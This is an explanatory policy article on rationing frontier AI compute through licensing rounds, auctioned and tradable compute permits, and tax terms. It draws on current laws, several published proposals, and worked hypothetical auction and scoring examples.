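# Allocating AI compute and frontier model access by licensing rounds, auctions and taxes

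## What would be allocated, and how allocation could steer development

Compute allocation determines who gets the computing power used for the most capable AI systems, how much they get, and when. At present, companies settle most of this among themselves through purchases, leases and partnerships. A government could settle part of it by issuing a limited number of licences to train very large models. It could release the licences in stages, auction them or attach taxes to them, and leave the licence holders to decide what to build. Governments already allocate radio spectrum and oil acreage in roughly this way.

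People have proposed parts of such a scheme for AI. In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models. The closest to a full scheme is "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues described in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), in which countries cap the production of compute and robots, auction tradable permits and pay out the revenue as a dividend. Nobody appears to have proposed a scheme that combines staged rounds, auctions and tax terms yet, so any worked example of one is hypothetical.

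### Compute, training runs and frontier models

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's rating in operations per second corresponds to the car's speed.

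A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model. To produce a new model, the developer starts with a network of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them as the network processes a very large amount of data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. It also uses compute, but running a single copy takes far less than training.

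A cap on cluster size would slow a large training run without preventing it, while a cap on total operations would limit the run however many chips the developer owned. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real use. A cluster of 20,000 such chips needs about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, the figure at which several American state laws begin to apply. A cluster of 100,000 needs 29 days. Both runs take roughly 69 million chip-hours.

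Regulators care about training compute because more of it has tended to produce better models. Performance on the training task improves predictably as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over the thirteen years to early 2024.

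### Why compute attracts regulators

In 2018, Tim Hwang raised the idea of governing AI through its hardware. The standard version of the argument is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which lists four properties that make compute easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people.

Large installations of AI chips are hard to hide. By one estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and the buildings that house them can cover several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can also cut off a user, and two users cannot have the same chip's output at the same moment. Neither is true of a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also easy to measure, since chips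 can be counted, their specifications are measurable, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, while talent has no comparable measure.

The last property is the small number of suppliers. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market in data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These figures are several years old and the shares may have shifted, but a government that wants to track chips still has only a few companies to monitor.

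The argument is stronger for hardware than for how people use it. A satellite image can reveal a data centre but not which model is training inside, and most large data centres mix AI with other work. To learn what the hardware is being used for, a regulator needs the operator to keep records and hand them over, which puts privacy and trade secrets at risk. The paper is mainly about whether its mechanisms are feasible, and its co-authors disagreed on which, if any, would be desirable. Heim and colleagues also disclose that several of them worked at OpenAI, which readers may reasonably hold against the paper because it discusses how to regulate OpenAI's main input.

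### Four things a government could ration

Chip manufacturers sell under private contracts to whichever customers they choose, and governments intervene mainly through export licences. A government could ration chips domestically by limiting annual production, an approach Sastry and colleagues call crude. A limit would raise prices for everyone, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips, and give the government no say over who received them.

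**Data-centre capacity** consists of installed, networked and powered chips. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the sites that can train large models, and they rent much of the capacity to others. Planning authorities and grid operators can also block a site, since it needs a building permit and a power connection to open, but they decide on grounds such as land and electrical load. Public programmes also give some researchers time on government-owned supercomputers.

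**Permission for a training run.** A developer in the United States or the European Union needs no outside consent to begin a training run. Its managers decide, sometimes under a written safety policy. Smith (2024) notes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that several companies have said they would halt development if evaluations during training revealed serious problems. Such a self-imposed halt is the closest current equivalent to a refused licence.

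The developer also decides who gets **access to a finished model**. It can sell access through an online interface, limit it to chosen customers, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), after which nobody controls who uses the model. Rationing at this stage comes late, because a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, so someone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model without a regulator noticing.

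A government could license more than one of these at once. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model there and a third before offering the model to customers. Smith treats chips and data centres as one stage, but they are worth separating because customs officers handle chip shipments, while planning officers handle buildings.

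The choice among the four also determines how closely a government can steer development. A chip lasts for years and its owner can use it for any purpose, so a limit on chips controls little beyond how fast the total stock grows. A permit for a training run covers one act by one developer, so the government can attach terms to that act, but someone must then check what happened inside the data center.

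### Three instruments

A licensing round is a competition with set dates in which a government offers a fixed number of licences and judges the applications together. Applicants compete on their work programmes, which list what they promise to do, whereas bidders in an auction compete on price. Tax terms are the fees, royalties, taxes and allowances that a government attaches to a licence or to compute itself, and a government can use them without limiting the number of licences.

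| The government sets | Licensing round | Auction | Tax terms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | A fixed number per round | A fixed number per sale | No number; cost restrains demand |
| When | The date of each round | The date of each sale | Any time, at the current rate |
| To whom | Applicants with the best promises | The highest eligible bidders | Anyone who pays |
| On what conditions | Each winner's own promises become binding | The same published terms for all | Conduct that earns a lower rate |
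| At what price | Usually a set fee | Whatever the bids reach | The rate itself |

Licensing rounds, auctions and taxes combine easily. Suppose a government announces six licences for training runs above 10^27 operations in one year and eight in the next. Any developer that passes a security audit may enter. The government auctions four of the first six licences, and a panel awards the other two for promised safety research. Every winner pays a royalty on revenue from its model, with a deduction for money it spends on outside evaluation. The number and timing of licences affect the pace of development, the audit requirement and the panel affect who takes part, and the deduction affects how the winners spend their money. The government does not decide whether the models write software or predict protein structures, or how they work internally.

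Sastry and colleagues sketch a design for staged release called a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and then resell them or lease time on them. The reserve's managers might review the evidence every six months. If AI were moving too fast for society to adapt, they could fill half of each order and hold the rest back for at least another six months. Sastry and colleagues also list drawbacks, including huge spending on chips that lose value in storage and a degree of control over a whole technical field that societies rarely give to policymakers.

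Allocation differs from prescription, in which the regulator specifies a model's design, the safety method its developer must use, or the purposes it may serve. Allocation requires less technical knowledge from the state, which matters if Smith is right that the science of evaluating AI systems is in its infancy and that the US federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. But officials who rank work programmes still need to know enough to tell good ones from bad, and Sastry and colleagues themselves call allocation a blunt tool because it relies on knowing in advance which projects will prove beneficial.

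Allocating and prescribing differ only in degree, since eligibility conditions are themselves rules. The conditions Smith wants in a licence include secure facilities, controls on who can reach the model's weights, evaluations at intervals during training and monitoring after release. A government that sets enough of these conditions has written a specification, and its auction only picks among firms that already build to it. At the other extreme, a flat tax on compute prescribes nothing. One rough test of how much a licensing scheme prescribes is how different two winners' projects could be while both kept their licences.

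### What the law does with compute today

Several laws already set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The first was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government before a frontier training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

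The EU applies its AI Act using two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video from text will normally count as general-purpose. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk". The Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission and allows it to argue that its model is an exception. *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds,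 report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. These articles do not limit the number of models, and the notification procedure does not require the provider to wait for approval.

Three American states use a higher figure, 10^26. California acted first, in September 2025, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York followed, and Illinois enacted its version in July 2026. The Illinois law requires developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers with more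 than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an outside auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws rations anything, so a developer that files its reports may train as many models of any size as it can afford. *California SB 53* (2025) states the legislature's intent to create more transparency (Emerging Technology Observatory copy).

Under a threshold, the number of covered models can change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number is rising faster under the EU's lower threshold, which Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross within months. Under a licensing scheme, the government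 would fix the number, and the price of a licence or the length of the queue would change instead.

Some proposals include part of an allocation scheme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only developers who accept oversight train potentially risky frontier systems, which amounts to licensing with no limit on the number of licences. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap inference rather than development, out of concern that a cap on development would damage research.

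### Where people disagree

Much of the argument is about measurement. A licence for 10^27 operations has little effect if an inspector can't verify the total, or if better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute. People also disagree about whether a high bid at auction would come from the developer with the best use for the licence or from the one with the most cash and the least concern for harm to others.

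Supporters of staged licensing rounds expect that a government could control the pace of AI development by controlling when the rounds are held. Sceptics expect developers to keep improving their models in ways the licences do not count, and governments to release more licences whenever a rival country pulls ahead. A country that rations compute on its own may slow its developers while the work continues elsewhere. Whether a scheme could survive that depends a good deal on who controls the supply of chips.

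## The case for auctioned and tradable compute permits

A government can decide how much frontier training to allow without knowing which developer would make the best use of it. It can fix the total, sell permits for small shares of it, and let developers trade them. Supporters take the idea from carbon markets, where a regulator caps emissions and companies trade the right to emit.

### Christoph's permits for training runs

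In February 2026, Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposed a market in compute permits for large training runs. Christoph is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies the economics of AI governance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Joel Christoph* page. He thinks AI policy is where climate policy was before carbon trading. More than 60 countries have national AI strategies and hundreds of companies have made voluntary safety commitments, but developers' financial incentives haven't changed. He would change them by pricing compute, which a regulator can measure.

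The regulator would first decide which training runs count as high-stakes, using a compute threshold and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute those runs may use in a given period. Developers would need a permit for each unit of compute used in such a run.

The number of permits would also depend on a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would examine the developer's safeguards and the chance that people could misuse its model, and their findings would raise or lower what the developer owes:

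permits needed = (compute used in the run ÷ compute per permit) × risk multiplier

A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 20 per cent fewer permits than one with a multiplier of 1, so better security or more thorough testing would save developers money. Christoph hopes that companies would then treat safety as a cost they can manage, whereas much of it is now public relations.

Developers could trade their permits. Christoph expects trading to move scarce compute to the developers who value it most and to reveal the cheapest way to comply, whereas detailed technical rules go out of date. Private exchanges are starting to list rented chip time, but Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* reports that differences in chips, locations and rental periods make it hard to match buyers with sellers. Permits would be easier to standardise because trading them transfers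 only permission, not hardware.

Christoph would enforce the permits through random audits and penalties that rise with repeated offences. He wants compliance to be cheaper than evasion. That requires large fines when audits are rare. If a developer could avoid buying $2 billion of permits and had a one-in-four chance of being caught by an audit, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion for cheating to cost more on average than complying.

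Random audits make the most sense when there are too many sites to inspect. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. A regulator could probably audit every run. Penalties that rise with each offence also do less to deter a developer that trains one big model a year, because its first offence may be the one that matters.

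Christoph would spend the auction revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. Groups of countries could also recognise each other's audits, so that a developer would not have to repeat an audit in each country. He argues that this would give countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America an alternative to depending on foreign suppliers or trying to build everything themselves. He doesn't say which government would collect the money or why it would agree to spend it abroad.

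Christoph acknowledges that compute doesn't directly measure harm, so he would keep incident reporting and rules for particular uses of AI alongside the permits. He also accepts that regulators would have trouble defining a high-stakes run, that developers might split their work to stay under the threshold, and that a government might use the monitoring system to spy on private research. The EU issued too many carbon permits at first and the price crashed. Christoph replies that regulators later tightened the cap and that covered emissions have now fallen by about 47 per cent, though some of that fall may have other causes. He also points to banking, where regulators already require more capital against riskier assets and cope with similar attempts to game the rules.

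Christoph's proposal is an outline. It gives no figures for the cap, the permit size or the range of the multiplier, and much depends on all three.

### Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, which Bornstein and Bedi published in January 2026 and revised in May, proposes a similar market for a different purpose. They object that AI companies improve their models by adding chips because that is simpler than making the models more efficient. The resulting costs shut out universities and small companies, and the electricity use adds to emissions.

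The paper proposes capping inference and exempting training, partly to protect research. It also targets inference because inference is the main source of revenue for companies such as OpenAI and, according to research the paper cites, accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions.

Each company above a set level of use would receive allowances every year, measured in units of power such as a megawatt. It could sell the ones it didn't need or save them for later years. The allowances would be free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them, a problem they call "AI leakage". The government would work out each company's share as follows:

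allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years as in the EU's carbon market. The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a government could raise it for a company that uses clean energy and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules the previous year or behaves like a monopolist.

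If the benchmark is 10 watts per unit of output and two companies each produce 100 units, both receive 1,000 watts of allowances. The company that needs 8 watts per unit uses 800 and can sell 200, while the one that needs 12 has to buy 200.

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would use less compute under their scheme. They assume that a company wants to reduce its model's error, which falls as 1/x^k, where x is the compute it uses and k is a positive constant. Each unit of compute costs a. With no scheme in place, the company does best by using

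x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now let companies trade allowances at a price of b per unit. A company that uses a unit gives up the chance to sell it, so the full cost of using one rises to a + b, and the best amount falls to

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1. If it received allowances for 10 units, it can sell the other 2.9 and ends up better off than before, but if it received only 5, it has to buy more and ends up worse off. In Bornstein and Bedi's own simulations, too, companies gain only when their allocation is large enough.

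The mathematics is correct, but the reduction comes entirely from the price b, because the size of a company's allocation does not appear in the formula for x*. A tax of the same size would have the same effect. Bornstein and Bedi also assume the price rather than derive it from supply and demand. If every company in the example received allowances for 10 units, all would want to sell and none would want to buy, so the price would fall to zero and each company would go back to using 10.

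The proof covers a single year and takes each company's allocation as given. But under the allocation formula, a company that uses more compute this year receives more allowances later. For a company exactly at the benchmark, one extra unit of use costs b now and brings in a future allowance worth nearly as much. Companies would still have a reason to use less power per operation, but much less reason to perform fewer operations. The formula also does not fix the total number of allowances. If the industry's output doubled while the benchmark fell by 10 per cent, the number of allowances would rise by 80 per cent unless the government scaled down every company's share.

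Small companies might also gain less than Bornstein and Bedi hope. Allowances grow with output, so a startup with a hundredth of a large company's output would have a hundredth as many to sell, even if the two were equally efficient. Still, free allowances are better for a startup than Christoph's auction, where every developer above the threshold has to pay.

The two schemes could coexist, since Christoph's covers training and Bornstein and Bedi's covers use, but neither would do much for the other's goals. A dangerous model can be very efficient to run, and Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would not directly limit its training. Christoph's multiplier would not penalise a developer with excellent safeguards for wasting a lot of electricity.

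### A worked auction

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator offers 100 permits for one year, each covering 10^25 operations. Developers A, B and C each plan one training run of 4 × 10^26 operations, worth $2.4 billion to A, $2.2 billion to B and $2.0 billion to C. The regulator raises the price per permit until the developers want no more than 100 permits in total.

Without risk multipliers, each of the three developers needs 40 permits, so together they want 120. C drops out when the price reaches $50 million per permit, because 40 permits then cost as much as its run is worth. A and B buy 40 each, and the regulator collects $4 billion. The remaining 20 permits go unsold because C needs 40 for its planned run.

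Now suppose evaluators give A a multiplier of 1.5, B 1.0 and C 0.8.

| Developer | Value of the run | Value per permit, unweighted | Multiplier | Permits needed, weighted | Value per permit, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.4bn | $60m | 1.5 | 60 | $40m |
| B | $2.2bn | $55m | 1.0 | 40 | $55m |
| C | $2.0bn | $50m | 0.8 | 32 | $62.5m |

This time A drops out first, at $40 million per permit, and B and C buy a total of 72 permits for $2.88 billion. The remaining 28 are fewer than half of what A needs. C's run is worth $400 million less than A's, but C wins because it needs far fewer permits.

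A now has a reason to improve its safeguards, which is the incentive Christoph wants to create. If A could bring its multiplier down to 1.0, it would need 40 permits and would outbid B at $55 million each. It would pay $2.2 billion for a run worth $2.4 billion, so it would be willing to spend up to $200 million on the improvement.

But the result depends heavily on the auction rules. The regulator could ask for all-or-nothing bids on whole runs, instead of raising a price per permit, and accept the combination with the highest total value. If each developer bids what its run is worth, A and B together bid $4.6 billion and need exactly 100 permits, while B and C bid $4.2 billion. A and B win, as they did without multipliers. If the regulator offered 99 permits, A and C would win with $4.4 billion. B and C would win only if the regulator offered fewer than 92.

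But developers need permits in large blocks. A power station that is one carbon permit short can burn a little less coal, while a developer with 39 of the 40 permits it needs must shrink its run, wait for the next sale or find a seller. A seller who knows this can demand a very high price for the last permit. Developers that fear ending up with too few permits may bid too cautiously. All-or-nothing bids remove that risk, but as the example shows, they can also cancel the effect of the multipliers.

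Trading after the auction wouldn't necessarily fix this. In the unweighted case, C could combine the 20 unsold permits with 20 from A or B, but the seller would have too few left for its own run. C could also use the 20 unsold permits for a run half the size, if a smaller model were still worth training. With so few bidders, one could buy 61 permits and leave no rival with enough for a full run.

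Multipliers also weaken the cap on compute. If all three developers reduced their multipliers to 0.8, they would need only 96 permits in total and all three runs could go ahead. The runs would use 1.2 × 10^27 operations, although the 100 permits are meant to limit the total to 10^27 operations. A regulator that cares mainly about safeguards might accept that. One that wants to slow the growth of training compute would need a second limit on total operations, or would have to adjust the multipliers so that they average 1.

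### Selling permits in stages

A regulator could sell permits in yearly batches and announce the size of each batch in advance, which would help developers decide how many chips to order. It could also hold some permits back until it had seen how the latest models behaved. That would give it more room to respond to problems, but developers would find it harder to plan.

Carbon caps usually fall over time. A compute cap could too, but the one in Plan A, the most detailed scenario, rises. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year in each country's total production. Under the plan, the United States is allowed up to 80 million robots and AI chips equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100s in 2032, when a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Rodriguez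 and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, describe the limit as one doubling a year, which may refer to the whole economy. The cap could extend to consumer chips if their production approached twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

A limit of fourfold growth a year is in line with recent growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an estimate that the total compute devoted to frontier models doubles every six months, which is the same rate. The cap would mostly restrain the further acceleration expected in the scenario, in which US output grows by more than 80 per cent a year from 2033 even with the restrictions. According to the same paper, selling permits before anyone builds the hardware has an advantage over taxing profits later, because companies would find it harder to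 avoid paying.

Countries would still have to agree on how to divide the cap, which the LessWrong reviewer expects to be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has.

The regulator also has to decide how long a permit lasts. Carbon markets commonly let companies save unused permits for later years, which is called banking. Banking smooths out the price and does little damage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is about as harmful next year as this year. Banking compute permits is riskier if the danger comes from the size of a single run. A developer that bought 40 permits a year for three years could use them all at once for a run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations, more than the entire yearly cap in the worked example.

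Permits that expire after a year prevent developers from saving them up for one very large training run, but they also give developers a reason to start training before they are ready so that the permits don't go to waste. A regulator could compromise by limiting how many permits developers can save, or by allowing saving and separately capping the size of any one run.

The **reserve price** is the lowest price the regulator will accept, and it matters more when there are few bidders. If C had never entered the unweighted auction, A and B would have needed only 80 of the 100 permits and could have bought them for almost nothing. With a reserve price of $30 million per permit, they would have paid a total of $2.4 billion. A reserve price works much like a tax when demand is weak, so it makes the scheme partly a price control.

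The regulator has to decide what to do with unsold permits. If it adds them to next year's batch, weak demand this year loosens next year's cap. If it cancels them, the yearly cap holds, but developers get no benefit from having used less.

### Who sets the multiplier

Christoph says that independent evaluations should inform the multiplier, but he doesn't say who would set it based on their findings. For a run that needs 40 permits at a multiplier of 1, changing the multiplier by 0.1 adds or removes four permits, worth $200 million at $50 million each.

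Developers should not choose and pay their own evaluators, because the evaluators would have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign the evaluators and pay them out of the auction revenue. It could then convert their findings into scores using a published table that, for example, gave a fixed reduction for passing a security test. Developers could predict their scores, but they would concentrate on whatever the table counted. If officials used their own judgment instead, they could consider a wider range of evidence, but developers would lobby them over small differences in scores.

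Timing is another problem, because a developer has to know its multiplier, and so how many permits it needs, before the model exists. Evaluators can examine the developer's security, training plan and earlier models, but they can't test the new model for dangerous abilities. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier and revise it after training. But if A bid with a multiplier of 1.0 and its finished model deserved 1.5, A would owe another 20 permits. There might be none for sale, and the regulator would be under heavy pressure to let A release a model that had already cost it billions.

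The multiplier also has to be more precise than current evaluations may allow. In the earlier rising-price auction, with B's multiplier still at 1.0 and C's at 0.8, A beats B only if its own multiplier is below about 1.09. Evaluators would have to defend the difference between 1.05 and 1.15, in a field whose methods Smith considers in their infancy. Broad bands such as 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 would be easier to justify, but a developer just inside the highest band would need 60 permits for a run that a slightly safer rival could do with 40.

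## The case for licensing rounds judged on conditions

A risk multiplier makes safer conduct cheaper, but a developer with enough money can still outbid a safer rival. A government could instead give licences to the applicants that promise the best conduct, and set the price separately. The argument for this is that a bid reflects what a training run is worth to the developer, but not the harm the model might do to other people. A government that cares about that harm should therefore ask applicants what they will do about it and hold them to their answers.

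### Three proposals for AI licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely after showing compliance with a set of safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. A development licence would come earlier, and might require the developer to protect the model against theft and to assess the risks before training starts.

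Some argue that a deployment licence may not be enough on its own, because someone could steal a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and give them to small groups of testers, so a model can have large effects before launch. American law already covers the development stage in a few fields. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security risks and accept inspections.

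The paper notes that a government could license either an activity or a company. The choice matters for allocation because a government that licenses training runs controls how many take place, whereas a licensed company might carry out any number. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk work, and thought requiring them for the models of 2023 might be excessive.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) borrows the procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify aircraft designs. A developer planning a run above a compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization, which would record the training timetable, how capable the developer expects the model to become during training, and the security measures the regulator has verified. The regulator would monitor the training and set the requirements for release, and the developer would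 plan experiments to test each requirement. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer could release it and which safeguards to maintain.

Salvador chose the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA knows what a safe aircraft has to do and how to test it, and *Certified Safe* lists both among the main problems still to solve for AI.

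Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes enforcing similar duties by denying large numbers of chips to any company that refused oversight. The duties would grow in phases as AI became riskier. Developers would first notify the government of each training run, then submit a structured argument that the run was safe, as nuclear operators do for a power plant, and might eventually need approval in advance. Data-centre auditors would receive anonymised reports of how operators were using their chips, and regulators could block the release of a finished model that failed independent tests.

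### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

None of the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom has a law requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model. The EU requires only notification, and the UK relies on partnerships between developers and its AI Security Institute, which tests models. Belfield's idea has made little progress within these jurisdictions because chip controls still apply mainly to exports.

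The United States has come closest to licensing, though mostly by accident. OpenAI called for licences in 2023, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a dramatic political shift since then, with the federal government opposing even state rules for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone.

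OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it more widely after the administration agreed in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it.

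Developers' proposals differ on whether the government should be able to refuse a release. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Days later, Anthropic proposed an FAA-style system in which the government could block or reverse a deployment, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Anthropic's proposal is close to the last stage of Salvador's scheme.

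Several bills in Congress contain parts of a licensing system. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would make release conditional on taking part in an Energy Department testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes much further. It would ban superintelligent systems and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass.

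The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties, but *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that it would license the organisations that audit developers, not the developers themselves. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may push for stricter rules. They will probably struggle, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), partly because Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

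### What a round adds to a licence

All of these are standing licences or close to it. Anyone who meets the standard for a standing licence gets one, as with a driving licence, whereas in a licensing round some qualified applicants miss out.

Suppose five developers meet the standard and each wants to do one large training run. All five runs go ahead under a standing licence, but only two do if the government holds a round with two licences. Standing licences can slow development by making developers spend time on safety work, but the government can't say in advance how many runs will take place.

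A standing licence also gives developers little reason to exceed the standard. In a round, a developer that promises only the minimum may lose to one that promises more, but only if there are more serious applicants than licences. Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so in a round with six licences, every applicant might win by promising the minimum.

Rounds also have set dates, so developers know when they can next apply. But a developer whose safe and useful project is ready a month too late may have to wait a year for the next round.

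### A round from notice to award

This round and its numbers are hypothetical. In January, the government announces two licences, each for one training run of up to 10^27 operations. The notice includes the timetable, the draft licence, and the scoring criteria and their weights. Publishing the weights first is important because officials who set them after reading the applications could choose the winner.

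Applicants then have to pass two checks to enter, the first of which is on security. Belfield refers to a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its model. No company had reached SL3 in September 2024, so a government that required it then would have had no eligible applicants. A pass-or-fail condition can therefore limit the number of runs more tightly than the number of licences does.

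In the second check, an applicant has to show that it can pay for the run and get the chips, because a winner that runs out of money leaves its licence unused. It also pays a deposit, which it loses if it breaks its promises. Large companies will find these requirements easier to meet than small ones. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise the compliance costs of smaller developers, and a regulator could also accept a smaller deposit for a smaller run.

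Eligible applicants submit a work programme with three parts:

- **Evaluations** cover the tests the developer will carry out during and after training, both for dangerous abilities and for whether the model reliably does what its developer intends.
- **Safety research** covers the staff, money and compute the developer will devote to it, and what it will publish.
- **Outside access** covers what independent testers may examine and for how long. Anderljung and colleagues stress that testers need enough time, money and access, and that their results should reach the public or a regulator.

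A panel marks each part out of 10. Four developers apply, and one fails the security check. The table shows the marks for the other three and their total scores under three sets of weights. The weights are listed in the order of evaluations, research and access.

| Developer | Evaluations | Safety research | Outside access | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 30/30/40 | Total at 30/50/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
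| D | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| E | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| F | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

D and E win if evaluations count for half. E and F win if outside access counts for 40 per cent or if safety research counts for half. If only one licence were on offer, each set of weights would produce a different winner.

A small change in the weights is enough to put F ahead of D. If research stays at 30 per cent and the government moves weight from evaluations to outside access, F overtakes D once access rises from 20 per cent to about 28. Neither developer's plans have changed, and there may be no objective way to choose between the two weights for access.

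The panel also needs a minimum score, or it would have to license the best applicants even if all of them were poor. If only one programme reaches the minimum, the government awards one licence and holds back the other. It publishes the marks and its reasons. D's licence would require its unusually thorough evaluations, while E's would require more research but less testing.

### Milestones and unused rights

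Winners receive their compute in three stages. Each may use 10^26 operations after the award, then continue to a total of 4 × 10^26 and finally 10^27 if it meets a milestone before each increase. With 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier, the stages would take about 29, 87 and 174 days of computing.

The first milestone might be a security inspection and tests on the partly trained model. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training to see whether its progress is predictable and manageable. The regulator could compare the results with the developer's forecast. If the model were far more capable than expected, the developer would have to explain why and perhaps add safeguards before continuing. The second milestone could require outside testers to finish their work and the developer to fix what they found.

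If 100,000 chips stood idle for two weeks while a developer waited, it would lose about $67 million, assuming a cost of $2 per chip-hour. It could avoid much of that loss by giving testers a saved copy of the model while training continued towards the next limit. This would also reduce the pressure on the regulator to approve a doubtful model quickly.

A winner that doesn't use its licence loses it, as with many oil licences. It might have six months to begin training and two years to finish. If it had a licence for 10^27 operations and stopped at 6 × 10^26, it would surrender the remaining 4 × 10^26. Without this rule, a developer could win a licence just to keep a rival from getting it, or hold it unused in the hope that chips would become cheaper.

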